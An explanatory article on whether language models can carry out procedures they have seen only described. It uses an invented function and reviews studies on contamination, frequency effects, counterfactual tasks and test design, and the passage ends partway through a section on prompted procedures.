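# Procedural knowledge in language models: can they carry out procedures they have only seen described?

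## What it means for a model to know a procedure

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit a very large body of writing. That writing includes many procedures, such as recipes, tax rules, school algebra and source code. A procedure is a fixed set of steps that turns any input of a given kind into an output. Some texts show a procedure applied to particular cases, but many only describe it, and researchers want to know whether a model can learn to carry out a procedure from the description alone. The answer matters for the choice of training data, since writing a one-line rule takes less work than writing a thousand solved problems. It also matters for safety, because Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, warn that instructions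 in training data could produce behaviour that nobody intended.

Take the equation 3x + 5 = 20. A training text might hold any of four things that bear on it:

- the bare answer, x = 5;
- a worked solution, which subtracts 5 from both sides to get 3x = 15 and then divides by 3;
- the rule that if ax + b = c, and a is not zero, then x = (c − b)/a;
- a function that computes the same thing, `def solve(a, b, c): return (c - b) / a`.

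A model that has memorised only the answer to 3x + 5 = 20 can answer that one question, but the answer doesn't help it solve 7x + 2 = 51. Worked solutions are more useful, because a model that has seen many of them can repeat the pattern with new numbers. How far the pattern extends depends on which cases the texts included. If every solved equation had a positive answer, a model might do well on equations like those and still fail on 4x + 9 = 1, where x is −2. The rule and the function cover all these equations, but neither contains a solved example. To get x = 5 from them, a model has to put 3, 5 and 20 in the right places and do the arithmetic.

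A *description* is text or code that states a procedure in general form, like the rule or the function above. A *worked example*, or demonstration, is a particular input with its output, with or without the intermediate steps. *Execution* means producing the output that the procedure defines for a given input. A model has *declarative knowledge* of a procedure if it can state the procedure, and *procedural knowledge* if it can execute the procedure correctly across inputs, including inputs it has never seen.

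Procedural knowledge in this sense comes in degrees. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) wanted mathematical tasks that two Cohere models could do reliably, which they defined as at least 80% correct on a hundred questions. The larger model, with 35 billion weights, reached that level on linear equations only when the researchers used equations with a positive solution. The rule x = (c − b)/a works the same way whatever the sign of the answer, so a model whose accuracy depends on the sign has not fully learned the rule, even if it can recite it.

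In the same paper, Ruis and colleagues use "procedural knowledge" to describe the content of training documents, and they include both general descriptions of a procedure and applications of it to particular numbers. They used influence functions, which estimate how much a single training document shifts a model's output, and reported that the influential documents often contain procedural knowledge. One of their examples is a description, a JavaScript function that computes the slope of a line through any two points. Other influential documents are worked examples that do similar arithmetic on other numbers. A finding that "procedural knowledge" in the training data matters therefore leaves open whether the model learned from the descriptions or the worked examples.

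### An invented procedure

Linear equations are easy to explain, but they are awkward to test with because any large model has been trained on a great many of them, and a correct answer might come from an equation it has already seen. Researchers call the presence of test questions in training data *contamination*. The usual safeguard in machine learning is to keep the test data separate from the training data, but Ruis and colleagues note that nobody can reasonably do this when the training data run to trillions of words and word-pieces. Searching for exact copies does not fully solve the problem, since the search can miss a rephrased test question that still raises a model's score.

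An invented procedure gets round this. Consider a function called Tarn, defined on the whole numbers from zero up:

```
def Tarn(x):
    if x % 2 == 0:
        return 3 * x - 4
    return x // 2 + 7
```

If x is even, the function Tarn returns 3x − 4. If x is odd, it returns x // 2 + 7, where `//` means dividing and dropping the remainder. So Tarn(10) = 26 and Tarn(11) = 12. The name gives no hint of the rule, so a model that has never seen the definition can only guess. If the model answers correctly on many inputs after seeing the definition, without having seen any solved cases of Tarn in between, the definition is the obvious source.

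For their main experiment, Cook and colleagues generated 1,000 short Python functions of this kind from loops, conditions and arithmetic, and gave them nonsense names. One, Blaankle, doubles a number and takes the absolute value. Every model they tested scored zero before training on this material.

Only the name and the combination of steps are new in Tarn. Models have seen many examples of telling odd from even, multiplying by three and halving, so success on Tarn would not be evidence that a model learned to halve from the definition. Tarn still suits the question here, which is whether a model can assemble familiar steps in an order it knows only from a description.

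Tarn also shows the advantage of a description over a few examples. Suppose a model sees only that Tarn(4) = 8, Tarn(10) = 26 and Tarn(20) = 56. All three fit the rule 3x − 4, and a model that adopts that rule will wrongly answer 29 for Tarn(11). More examples would help if some of them had odd inputs. The description states what to do with even and odd inputs in two lines, so the model doesn't have to infer either rule.

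### How a description reaches a model

Training usually begins with *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict each *token*, a word or piece of a word, in a large, varied collection of text from the tokens before it. Its error is measured by the *next-token loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. After each batch of text, an algorithm makes small changes to the weights that would have lowered the loss. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a much smaller collection chosen for a purpose, such as teaching the model to follow instructions. After training, a user types a *prompt* and the model continues it one token at a time, with its weights unchanged.

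Training on the definition of Tarn and training on its answers are both next-token prediction, yet they reward different things. Cook and colleagues write the difference as two losses. Let c be a short text that points to the procedure, for instance a request for the Python function Tarn, and let s be the text of the definition. The *declarative loss* is

−log p(s | c),

which is low when the model, given the pointer, finds the definition probable. Now let x be an input and y the correct output. The *execution loss* is

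−log p(y | c, x),

which is low when the model, given the pointer and the number 11, finds 12 probable. The number 12 appears nowhere in the declarative loss. A model could bring that loss close to zero by learning the definition as a string of symbols, the way a child might learn a song in a foreign language. The central question of this field is whether, and under what conditions, training that lowers the declarative loss on Tarn also lowers the execution loss on Tarn.

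A description can reach a model in three places, and the place makes a large difference to how hard the task is.

A procedure's definition may appear in the pretraining data once or ten thousand times, in several wordings, with or without solved cases on the same page, and outside researchers seldom know which. Models learn most of the procedures they use during pretraining, so it is the most important of the three places where a definition can appear. It is also the hardest to draw clean conclusions from.

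In fine-tuning, the researcher decides what the model is trained on and how often. Cook and colleagues went through the material five times in each training stage, and they could guarantee that the functions they tested appeared as source code and never with an input and its output.

If the user pastes the definition into the prompt and asks for Tarn(11), the definition is an *in-context description*. The model can read it while answering, so it only has to follow the definition and doesn't have to remember it.

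When the definition came from training, the prompt contains only the procedure's name. The model must already have stored the definition, and it must connect the name to that definition and apply it. Researchers call this *out-of-context reasoning*, which means answering with information that was in the training data but is not in the prompt. Cook and colleagues describe the in-context ideal as a universal interpreter, a system that returns the right output for any definition and input. They also ask whether training can build a particular definition into the weights, so that the name alone is enough. Even where this worked in their experiments, it was less reliable than putting the definition in the prompt.

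### Two ways of using a description learned in training

Suppose a model saw the definition of Tarn during fine-tuning and now gives the right answer for Tarn(11). It could have done this by *recall then execute*, in which the model retrieves the definition, often by writing it out, and then follows it as if the user had supplied it. This requires a good memory for text and a general ability to follow written instructions, and most current models have a fair amount of both. The only change specific to Tarn that the model needs is the ability to recall its definition.

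The model could instead carry out Tarn directly from its weights, without retrieving the text, much as an adult adds 8 and 5 without going over any rule for addition. This would be a stronger form of learning. The model could use Tarn as one step in a longer task without stopping to quote the definition.

A model's output gives some evidence about which of the two is happening. The model can write intermediate steps before its answer, which is called a *chain of thought*, or give the answer at once, which is called *direct answering*. A chain of thought that begins by quoting the definition is a clear case of recall then execute, and its mistakes are easy to diagnose. A model that writes that odd numbers get "x // 2 + 5" and arrives at 10 has recalled the definition incorrectly, while one that quotes the definition correctly but arrives at 13 has made a mistake in applying it.

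Other cases are harder to classify. A chain of thought might run "11 is odd, half of it is 5, add 7, 12" and never state the rule. The model may have retrieved the definition without writing it down, or it may be carrying out Tarn without retrieving it. A model that answers directly can't write the definition down first. Cook and colleagues found that models answered some questions correctly this way about functions they knew only from source code, though fewer than with a chain of thought. They take this as a sign that the models can perform several steps internally while producing a single token. That seems right, but those steps could include retrieving something like the definition in early layers and applying it in later ones. The answer would be "12" either way, so researchers have to look at the computation inside the network to distinguish the two.

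### Knowing how and knowing that

Gilbert Ryle's *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945) distinguished having a rule from being able to use it. It attacked the view that acting intelligently always comes down to considering the right truths. Ryle imagined a good chess player who tells a bad one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The bad player memorises them all and can recite them on demand, but still plays badly. Ryle argued that he may not think of the right maxim when he needs it, and that even if he does, he may not see how to apply it. These failures are quite close to the two errors in the Tarn example, misremembering and misapplying.

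Ryle argued that accepting more truths does not give someone the ability to apply a rule. He used Lewis Carroll's puzzle about a pupil who accepts the premises of an argument but cannot see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, then the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this too, but still does not see that the conclusion follows. However many statements the teacher adds, the pupil still has to make the inference, and making an inference is something one does. Ryle concluded that "knowing a rule is knowing how" and that people show they know a rule by acting in accordance with it.

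The opposing position, *intellectualism*, holds that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that. It has revived over roughly the last two decades, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*. Its defenders need to explain why someone who watches a swimmer and correctly believes "that is a way I could swim" may still not know how to swim. They commonly reply that the person must grasp the way of swimming in a practical form, a notion critics find obscure. The philosopher Carlotta Pavese tries to make it precise with a comparison to computer programs, which break a task down into the smallest operations a given system can perform. On her account, a set of instructions amounts to know-how only for a system that can already do each step. Whether Tarn's source code meets this condition depends on whether the model can tell odd from even, multiply, halve and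 add.

Psychologists have their own version of the distinction and an account of how people move from one kind of knowledge to the other. In *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill*, John Anderson (1982) proposed that a learner first stores instructions as facts. General-purpose mental procedures then *interpret* those facts, roughly as a computer runs a program by reading it line by line. This is slow, and learners often rehearse the instructions to themselves to keep them in mind. Practice leads to what Anderson called *knowledge compilation*, in which sequences of steps merge into single steps and the facts become part of the steps, so the learner no longer has to look them up.

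He gave the example of three high-school students who had just read a textbook passage on two-column proofs in geometry, where each line needs a reason beside it. The passage did not give a procedure for finding the reasons, but all three managed the first exercise with some success by applying general problem-solving habits to what they had read. The gaps in the passage still led to errors. All three misunderstood how to tell whether a rule implies a statement (two checked only that the rule's conclusion matched and ignored its conditions), and they needed further teaching.

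In models, recalling a procedure and then executing it resembles Anderson's interpretive stage, and executing it without retrieval resembles compiled skill. This is only an analogy, and it fails in several ways.

The most important difference is practice. In Anderson's theory, people compile a skill by performing it repeatedly. A model trained only on the definition of Tarn never performs Tarn and only practises predicting the definition's text. Nothing in the theory implies that this should lead to compilation, so if compilation does happen in models, it needs another explanation. Later work also makes examples more central to human learning. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) describe a process in which people first solve new problems by analogy with a stored example, then develop a general rule with practice and stop consulting the example. They treat this as the principal route from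 declarative to procedural knowledge, so on this account people mostly do not learn procedures from bare descriptions either.

Anderson's model of the mind also keeps facts and skills in separate stores. A language model has a single set of weights, and training on definitions and training on answers change the same numbers. To call a model's knowledge declarative or procedural is to classify what it can do, which says nothing about where or how the knowledge is stored. (The separation is not so clean in people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the amnesiac patient HM, who got better at tracing a star in a mirror although he could form no new memories of facts. He needed a fresh explanation of the task before each trial, and some philosophers take this to show that facts play a part even in motor skill.)

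Ryle's contrast between reciting and performing also changes for a language model, because reciting a procedure can be the first step in carrying it out. Ryle's chess player gains nothing by reciting maxims aloud. But when a model writes out the definition of Tarn, the definition becomes part of the text it continues from, and the model is then in the same position as one whose user pasted the definition in.

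### What "without worked examples" can mean

Claims that a model learned a procedure "without worked examples" are ambiguous, and a good deal of apparent disagreement between studies comes from this.

In the narrow sense, the model has seen no worked examples of *this* procedure. It has never seen Tarn(10) = 26 or any other solved case of Tarn, but it may have seen many solved cases of other procedures together with their definitions. Cook and colleagues use this narrow sense in their main experiment. They gave the model source code and 30 solved cases for each of 100 invented functions, and only source code for another 100, then tested it on the second group. Their method, Programming by Backprop, relies on the solved functions to teach the model how source code relates to behaviour in general.

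In the wide sense, the model has seen no worked examples of *any* procedure. No language model in use literally meets this condition, because pretraining text contains much solved arithmetic and code printed next to its output. Researchers can, however, apply the condition to fine-tuning alone, so that the model is trained only on definitions at that stage. Any ability to turn definitions into behaviour must then come from pretraining.

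The difference resembles that between two students who read the last chapter of a textbook but skipped its exercises. One did the exercises in all the earlier chapters, while the other has only ever read. If the first student can use the last chapter's rule, that is an achievement, but it tells us little about how the second will do. Similarly, a model that executes Tarn after seeing a hundred other functions with solved cases has learned Tarn from a description, but it may owe its ability to learn that way to the solved cases. Even the narrow sense needs some care, because one of the hundred functions might share a branch with Tarn. If one also returned 3x − 4 for even numbers, the model would have practiced half of the procedure under another name.

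## Testing for a procedure rather than remembered answers

A shared branch is one of several things that can make a model appear to have learned Tarn when it has not. The model may have met the same function under another name, its training may have included inputs close to the test inputs, or the wording of a question may reveal the rule. Designing a test is mostly a matter of ruling these out. This is worth doing because in several well-known experiments, models with near-perfect scores on an ordinary test did badly once researchers made it stricter.

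### Building a test for Tarn

The tester starts with an invented procedure, such as Tarn, and questions the model about it before the model has seen the definition. If the model already answers 26 for Tarn(10), its later success is weak evidence that it used the definition.

Next, the tester decides which inputs to hold out. If the model trains only on the definition, every input is new. If it also trains on solved cases, testers usually hold out a random tenth of them, which is a weak safeguard because the model can guess a missing answer from its neighbours. For example, if training includes Tarn(39) = 26 and Tarn(43) = 28 but not Tarn(41), the model can guess 27. Holding out every odd input is stricter, because correct answers on odd inputs would then have to come from the definition.

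The inputs should also vary in size and in how often they appear in ordinary text. Tarn takes the same steps for 2,000 as for 2,346, but 2,000 is far more common in text, so a gap in accuracy within such pairs suggests that the model relies on familiar numbers. Five-digit inputs show whether the rule extends to larger numbers. The tester should also check the plain arithmetic, such as 3 × 48,212 − 4, because a model that can't do it will fail Tarn even if it knows the procedure.

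The controls need several copies of the same model, each with different training:

- One copy reads text that mentions the name Tarn but never gives its rule.
- Another reads the definition of a different function under the name Tarn, say 5x + 2 for even numbers and x // 3 + 1 for odd ones. The two rules never agree on any input, so this copy should score zero by Tarn's rule and well by its own.
- A third reads a paraphrase in words: triple an even number and subtract four; halve an odd number, ignore any remainder and add seven.

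The table gives five sets of invented results to illustrate what such a test might produce. Each figure is the percentage of answers that are correct by Tarn's rule, and "code" means the copy trained on the original definition.

| Name only | Other rule | Code, small even | Code, small odd | Code, five digits | Paraphrase | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 96 | 95 | 89 | 94 | The model learned Tarn from its description |
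| 58 | 55 | 96 | 95 | 89 | 94 | The model knew the rule already, or the questions leak it |
| 1 | 0 | 95 | 2 | 46 | 48 | The model has only the even branch |
| 1 | 0 | 96 | 94 | 8 | 93 | The model fails on large numbers, for a reason still to be found |
| 1 | 0 | 96 | 95 | 89 | 7 | The model can learn Tarn from code but not from prose |

If a model's accuracy collapses on five-digit inputs, it may be unable to do the arithmetic, or it may have learned something narrower than the rule. Giving it the same sums without mentioning Tarn helps separate these explanations. If it gets 3 × 48,212 − 4 right, arithmetic is not the obstacle, and the second explanation is probably correct.

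Each score is also only an estimate of the model's true accuracy. If that accuracy is 90%, a score on 100 questions has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points, so a difference of 4 points between two conditions could easily be due to chance.

### Familiar numbers

Nobody can measure the effect of a number's frequency without counting how often it occurs in the training data, and most developers keep their data private. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, worked with three models from the research group EleutherAI, whose pretraining text is public. They asked for sums and products in which the first number was below 100 and the second ran from 1 to 50. They then ranked the first numbers by frequency and defined the *performance gap* as

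accuracy on the most frequent tenth − accuracy on the least frequent tenth.

With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, averaged 35.9% accuracy on multiplication, with a gap of 77.6 percentage points between common and rarer numbers. On addition problems, it averaged 88.2%, with a gap of 16.8 points. Even the rarer numbers appeared in the training data on the order of millions of times.

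Some of the accuracy gap between frequent and rare numbers probably reflects difficulty, because frequent numbers tend to be small or round, and 20 × 7 is easier than 83 × 7 for anyone. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and accept that other factors may contribute. Still, accuracy was more than 20 points higher for 24 than for 23, and the sizes of those numbers can't explain that difference.

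Giving the model more examples did not close the accuracy gap between frequent and rare numbers. In one version, the researchers replaced the multiplication sign with "#", so that the model had to infer the operation from the examples. Accuracy rose from 3.1% with two examples to 11.0% with sixteen, but most of the improvement was on frequent numbers, and the gap widened from 14.1 to 39.6 percentage points.

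The gap disappeared in one task, converting decades into years, which only requires adding a zero. GPT-J reached 100% accuracy there with sixteen examples. On converting years into months, it reached 56.7%, with a gap of 58.7 points. A model that gets every answer right has no gap, whatever its method, so these results don't show that GPT-J had a general rule for decades but not for years. Razeghi and colleagues say that a gap of zero would probably not be enough to demonstrate reasoning.

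### Familiar rules

A rule can also be common or rare, and a model may have a procedure that works only for the common version. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested this by changing a condition in each of eleven tasks that models did well on, while leaving the general method the same. One task was adding two-digit numbers in bases other than ten. In base 9 the digits run from 0 to 8, and a column carries when it reaches nine. So 46 + 35 is 82, because 6 + 5 is eleven, which is one nine and two left over. Adding the same digits as in base 10 gives 81.

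A model might fail simply because it overlooked the instruction about the base. To check, Wu and colleagues also asked for the number that comes after a given one, which is a much easier question but still has a different answer in each base. These are GPT-4's results, in percent:

| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
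| Chain of thought | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Chain of thought and 16 solved examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |
| Check: the next number | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |

GPT-4 passed the comprehension check 90% of the time in base 9 but added correctly only 38.6% of the time, so misreading the instruction explains little of the drop. A better objection is that some bases are harder to add in. Wu and colleagues concede that sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average than in base 10, and that base 11 needs an extra digit symbol. But GPT-4 did better in base 16, which needs six extra symbols, than in base 11, and better in base 8 than in base 9. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, so the scores follow how common a base is much more closely than how hard it is.

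The sixteen examples raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 from 38.6% to 88.4%. A model with no idea how to add in base 9 is unlikely to have learned it from sixteen sums, so GPT-4 probably already had a good part of a general procedure and often failed to use it without examples. Wu and colleagues emphasise the gap that remained, but they also say that reasoning and reciting can coexist.

The researchers found the same kind of drop in programming. Python numbers the items in a list from 0. They invented a language called ThonPy, which numbers them from 1 but is otherwise identical, and asked GPT-4 what short programs in each language would return. With a chain of thought, its accuracy fell from 73.5% in Python to 24.8% in ThonPy, although it answered 90.9% of simpler ThonPy questions correctly. So a model given source code as the description of a procedure can read every line correctly and still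 run it by the rules of the language it knows best.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted such failures in *Embers of Autoregression*, based on how developers train language models. A system that learns by predicting the next word of internet text should do better on tasks that are common in that text, and when the correct answer is itself a likely piece of text. One of their tests used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Decoding takes the same steps for any shift, but a shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common online as a shift of 12 because people use it to hide spoilers and punchlines.

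In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. When the same sentence had a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". The wrong answer is fluent and has the right number of words. Similarly, GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when McCoy and colleagues changed the constants to 7/5 and 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

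GPT-4 also decoded messages more accurately when the hidden text was a likely sequence of words (51% correct) than when it was an unlikely one (13%). The procedure is the same whatever the message says, so a system that simply shifted letters would score the same on both. GPT-4 must have had some decoding procedure, because guessing alone would not recover half of the likely messages. But a tendency to write plausible English seems to have often overridden its letter-shifting.

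*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes a useful control: give the model random strings of letters and ask which of the 26 possible shifts produced them. Random strings contain no message, so every shift is equally plausible, and a preference for any shift reflects the model's own bias. A tester could do the same with Tarn by asking for the outputs of functions that don't exist. If the model usually guesses double the number, a function that doubles even numbers would be a poor choice.

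### Cases missing from the middle

Frequency tests rely on what happens to be in the training data. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) controlled the data in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, which form a grid of 10,000 sums. When they trained it on a random 70% of the grid, it got all of the remaining sums right, so by the usual standard of machine learning it had learned to add.

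The researchers then retrained GPT-2 with a square block missing from the middle of the grid. The block held the 441 sums in which both numbers lay between 40 and 60, and the training set now covered more than 95% of the grid. GPT-2 answered correctly near the edges of the block but failed further in, leaving what the researchers call a hole. Holes also appeared when they moved the block, used a wider range of numbers, or switched to the larger models Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5. When they shrank the block to a side of 10, GPT-2 got every sum in it right, because each missing sum now had close neighbours in the training set. Testing with only small blocks would therefore have missed the problem.

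Hu and colleagues call this *case-based* reasoning, as opposed to *rule-based* reasoning, in which accuracy doesn't depend on which cases are missing. The distinction isn't absolute, because even a person adding 42 and 57 by columns relies on memorised cases, namely 2 + 7 = 9 and 4 + 5 = 9. The researchers therefore count a model as rule-based if a training set of reasonable size can cover the facts it has to memorise.

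The pattern of failures changed when the model learned to write out its working column by column. It now solved 42 + 43, which lies inside the block, but almost never 47 + 48. Adding the units of 47 and 48 carries a 1, so the tens column becomes 4 + 4 + 1, and that step appeared nowhere in training. The model had learned to break a sum into columns, which is a real part of the procedure, but it had also learned each column as a separate fact. Accuracy rose a good deal for the larger blocks, and the failures now occurred at the unseen steps.

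These models had seen only worked examples of addition, never a rule, so the experiment shows how examples alone can leave gaps but provides no evidence about descriptions. A similar experiment could test a description by training a model on the definition of Tarn and on solved even inputs, then giving it odd ones. If the model failed on all the odd inputs, that would show that the definition had contributed nothing beyond what the examples provided.

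### New numbers in old problems

The most widely discussed test of this kind uses school mathematics. GSM8K is a public collection of more than 8,000 word problems that need only the four basic operations. It is so popular that its questions may well be in models' training data. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times. The solution steps are the same in every version, so a model that knows the method should score about as well on the new versions as on the originals.

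The researchers tested 25 models. Scores varied between sets of new versions of the questions, by more than 12 points for Google's Gemma2-9B, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. For 21 of the models, the score on the original questions was towards the high end of the range for the new ones, but for some models, including GPT-4o, the drop on the new questions was negligible. The researchers suggested contamination as one possible explanation for the higher scores on the original questions. They also proposed a stronger hypothesis, that current models cannot reason logically and instead imitate solution steps from their training data.

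Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main test on 20 of the open models and found the evidence weaker than it looked. Fifty versions of one question are not fifty independent questions, because a hard template is hard in every version. They therefore gave each template its own baseline. In simplified notation, their fuller model is

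log-odds of a correct answer = u + βV + δγ,

where u is the baseline for the template, V is 1 for a new version and 0 for the original, and γ measures how large the numbers in the question are. To get γ, they add up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers, so a question that contains 12 and 350 has a γ of about 3.6. If β is clearly below zero, the new versions are harder for some reason other than the size of their numbers.

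Without the γ term, the difference between old and new versions was statistically significant for 8 of the 20 models. The numbers in the new versions were larger overall, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase. When Długosz and colleagues accounted for the larger numbers, the difference was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

A non-significant result doesn't prove that there was no drop, because with only 100 original questions, a true fall of a few points is easy to miss. A striking number of the original 25 models did score lower on the new versions, but they all answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions were slightly easier than the new versions, perhaps because their numbers were smaller, every model's score would have fallen. This evidence is not enough to support the original claim about logical reasoning.

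The repeat is most useful for its possible explanations of why particular models failed. Długosz and colleagues changed the format of the eight solved examples in the prompt, including one format in which the model wrote a Python function and an interpreter ran it. For Microsoft's phi-2, the drop disappeared with code but persisted in ordinary prose, which suggests weak arithmetic. For Gemma-2b, it persisted in plain prose but disappeared when the prompt asked the model to list the known quantities first, so the model may have had trouble keeping track of what each number referred to. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B showed the drop only with the original prompt, and the researchers found no explanation for this except patterns learned in training. They based these explanations on outputs alone and present them as hypotheses.

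Mirzadeh and colleagues also found that accuracy fell by up to 65% when they added a clause to each problem that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. The repeat did not examine this result. Including solved examples with similar distractions in the prompt did not fix this weakness. The weakness is serious, but it has more to do with deciding which numbers to use than with carrying out the steps. The equivalent for Tarn would be a question that mentions a second, irrelevant number.

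### What changes with reasoning models

The models in these experiments are old for this field. Developers have since trained models to write a long chain of thought before they reply, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to a rewarded answer. People usually call these *reasoning models*. OpenAI released an early one, o1-preview, in September 2024. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) ran part of their earlier set of tests on it in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*.

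On shift ciphers, linear functions and three other tasks, o1-preview scored about the same on common and rare versions, while older models had shown large differences on at least some of these tasks. But most of o1-preview's scores were close to 100%, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When the words to be sorted all began with *i*, o1-preview did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. When the cipher messages were made of less likely text, scores were again higher for a shift of 13 than for a shift of 12.

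o1-preview was still more accurate when the correct answer was more likely. On ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. Both figures are far better than GPT-4's, but the gap between them is just as large. Where accuracy was about equal, the model sometimes still wrote more hidden reasoning for the rarer task, a difference that a test of accuracy alone would miss. For example, it scored 100% when forming acronyms from first letters and 99.9% when forming them from second letters, but used far more tokens on the second task.

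Later work finds that models, at least small ones, still have trouble when a problem's premises contradict what they have memorised. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two models trained with reinforcement learning on such problems. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the model with 7 billion weights, and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the one with 3 billion. The paper concludes that models "consistently" recite memorised knowledge in these cases. Unless guessing accounts for much of the score, that seems too strong, since the larger model still got about two in five problems right.

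*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reuses the addition prompt of Wu and colleagues and prints several replies to 66 + 50 in base 7. One reply gives 116, which is the base-10 sum. Others convert the numbers to base 10 as 48 and 35, add them to get 83, and convert back to the correct answer, 146. These replies show that models trained to reason can still make the old mistake, but they are too few to show how often each result occurs.

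Models' disadvantage on rare rules has shrunk most on easy tasks. In these later tests, models still favored likely text, and familiar rules still interfered. The percentages are not a reliable guide to the large systems of 2026, which need to be tested on harder items for the same reason o1-preview did.

### Slips, people and tools

A model may have the procedure and still give a wrong answer because of a slip, as competent people do in long calculations. An accuracy score doesn't distinguish a slip from a missing procedure, but the wrong answers themselves often help to. For example, Tarn(48,213) is 24,113. A model that answers 144,635 has used the even branch for an odd number, one that answers 24,106 has omitted the step of adding 7, and one that answers 24,123 has probably made a slip in the addition.

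Breaking accuracy down by input shows whether the errors cluster. If they occur only on odd inputs, the model is missing a branch, whereas slips should occur on both odd and even inputs. Asking the same question several times also helps, since a slip should appear in some answers but not others. Hu and colleagues sampled ten answers for each sum, and in the worst parts of the holes almost none were correct, which looks much more like a missing step than a series of slips. But slips need not be entirely random. GPT-4 made more cipher errors when the correct text was unlikely, and a tester who varied only the length of the message would have missed this pattern.

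Measuring accuracy by problem length can help distinguish occasional slips from a learned pattern that doesn't extend to longer problems. Slips should make accuracy decline gradually, because longer problems leave more room for error, while a sudden drop just beyond the longest training cases suggests a pattern that doesn't extend. The two can occur together. Wu and colleagues found that when GPT-4 went from adding two-digit numbers to adding four-digit numbers, its accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. The base-10 decline looks like the usual effect of longer sums. In base 9, the model already got most two-digit sums wrong, so length can't be the main cause of its errors.

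When a model writes its steps down, checking each step gives the clearest evidence. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned models to follow an addition program line by line. The models always chose the right line to execute next, but occasionally removed two digits from a list when they should have removed one. They had learned the procedure's structure but carried out one operation unreliably. GPT-2's failure on 4 + 4 + 1 was different because a step it needed was never available to it.

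Defenders of the models also point out that people do better on familiar cases. Most adults would be slow and make mistakes when calculating in base 9. Wu and colleagues reply that people could probably manage given enough time, and that doing badly under pressure doesn't show a lack of competence. This is a hypothesis, which they did not test on people. On acronyms, o1-preview behaved much as they expect people to, taking longer over the rare version and getting it right.

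The comparison with people matters less here than in arguments about whether models are intelligent. If a person had time to work out base-9 sums and still got only 39% right, nobody would say that the person had mastered base-9 addition, even if the failing were common. Someone can know a procedure and still do better on familiar cases, so the test is how far accuracy falls on unfamiliar ones and whether more time or a few examples restore it.

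Many models can now write a program and have an interpreter run it. McCoy and colleagues suggest this as one way to get round the influence of probability, but it also changes what the test measures. Długosz and colleagues found that the effect of large numbers was no longer significant when Python did the arithmetic, though the model still had to work out from the story which numbers to combine. Tarn questions have no story, so if the definition is in the prompt, the model only has to copy it into the interpreter and add a line that calls Tarn(48213), and Python carries out the procedure. If the definition came from training, the model has to recall it accurately, so the test measures memory for the text. A tester can separate recall from execution by running the same questions with the interpreter on and off. A model that scores 95% with it and 40% without it remembers the definition of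 Tarn well enough to write it down, but cannot reliably carry it out.

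## Following a procedure written in the prompt

If the definition of Tarn is in the prompt, any mistake must come from misreading it or carrying it out incorrectly. A model's accuracy in this setting is the natural baseline for its accuracy on procedures described only in its training data, which is usually lower. A model that can't run Tarn with its code in the prompt is unlikely to do so from memory.

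Early work on this question used worked examples rather than descriptions alone. In *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022) wrote out algorithms in the prompt in great detail, a method they called *algorithmic prompting*. Compared with the best earlier prompts, it cut errors about tenfold on parity (deciding whether a list holds an odd or even number of ones), ninefold on addition, fivefold on multiplication and twofold on subtraction. But the worked examples spelled out the steps, so the models could copy a pattern as well as follow a rule. The results show that explicit steps help, but not how well the models would have done with a rule alone.

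### How errors add up

A single use of Tarn takes two or three steps, and most current models could probably manage that with the code in the prompt. Longer procedures are harder because each step depends on the one before. For example, applying Tarn five times, starting from 21, should give 17, 15, 14, 38 and 110. If the model writes 16 instead of 15 for the second result, it then takes the wrong branch, because 16 is even and 15 is odd, and it ends at 380 instead of 110.

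If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and the model never corrects a mistake, it completes *t* steps with probability *p*ᵗ. At 99% accuracy per step, 100 steps succeed 0.99¹⁰⁰ of the time, or about 37%. The same formula gives the longest task a model can finish with a chosen probability *s*:

t = ln(s) / ln(p).

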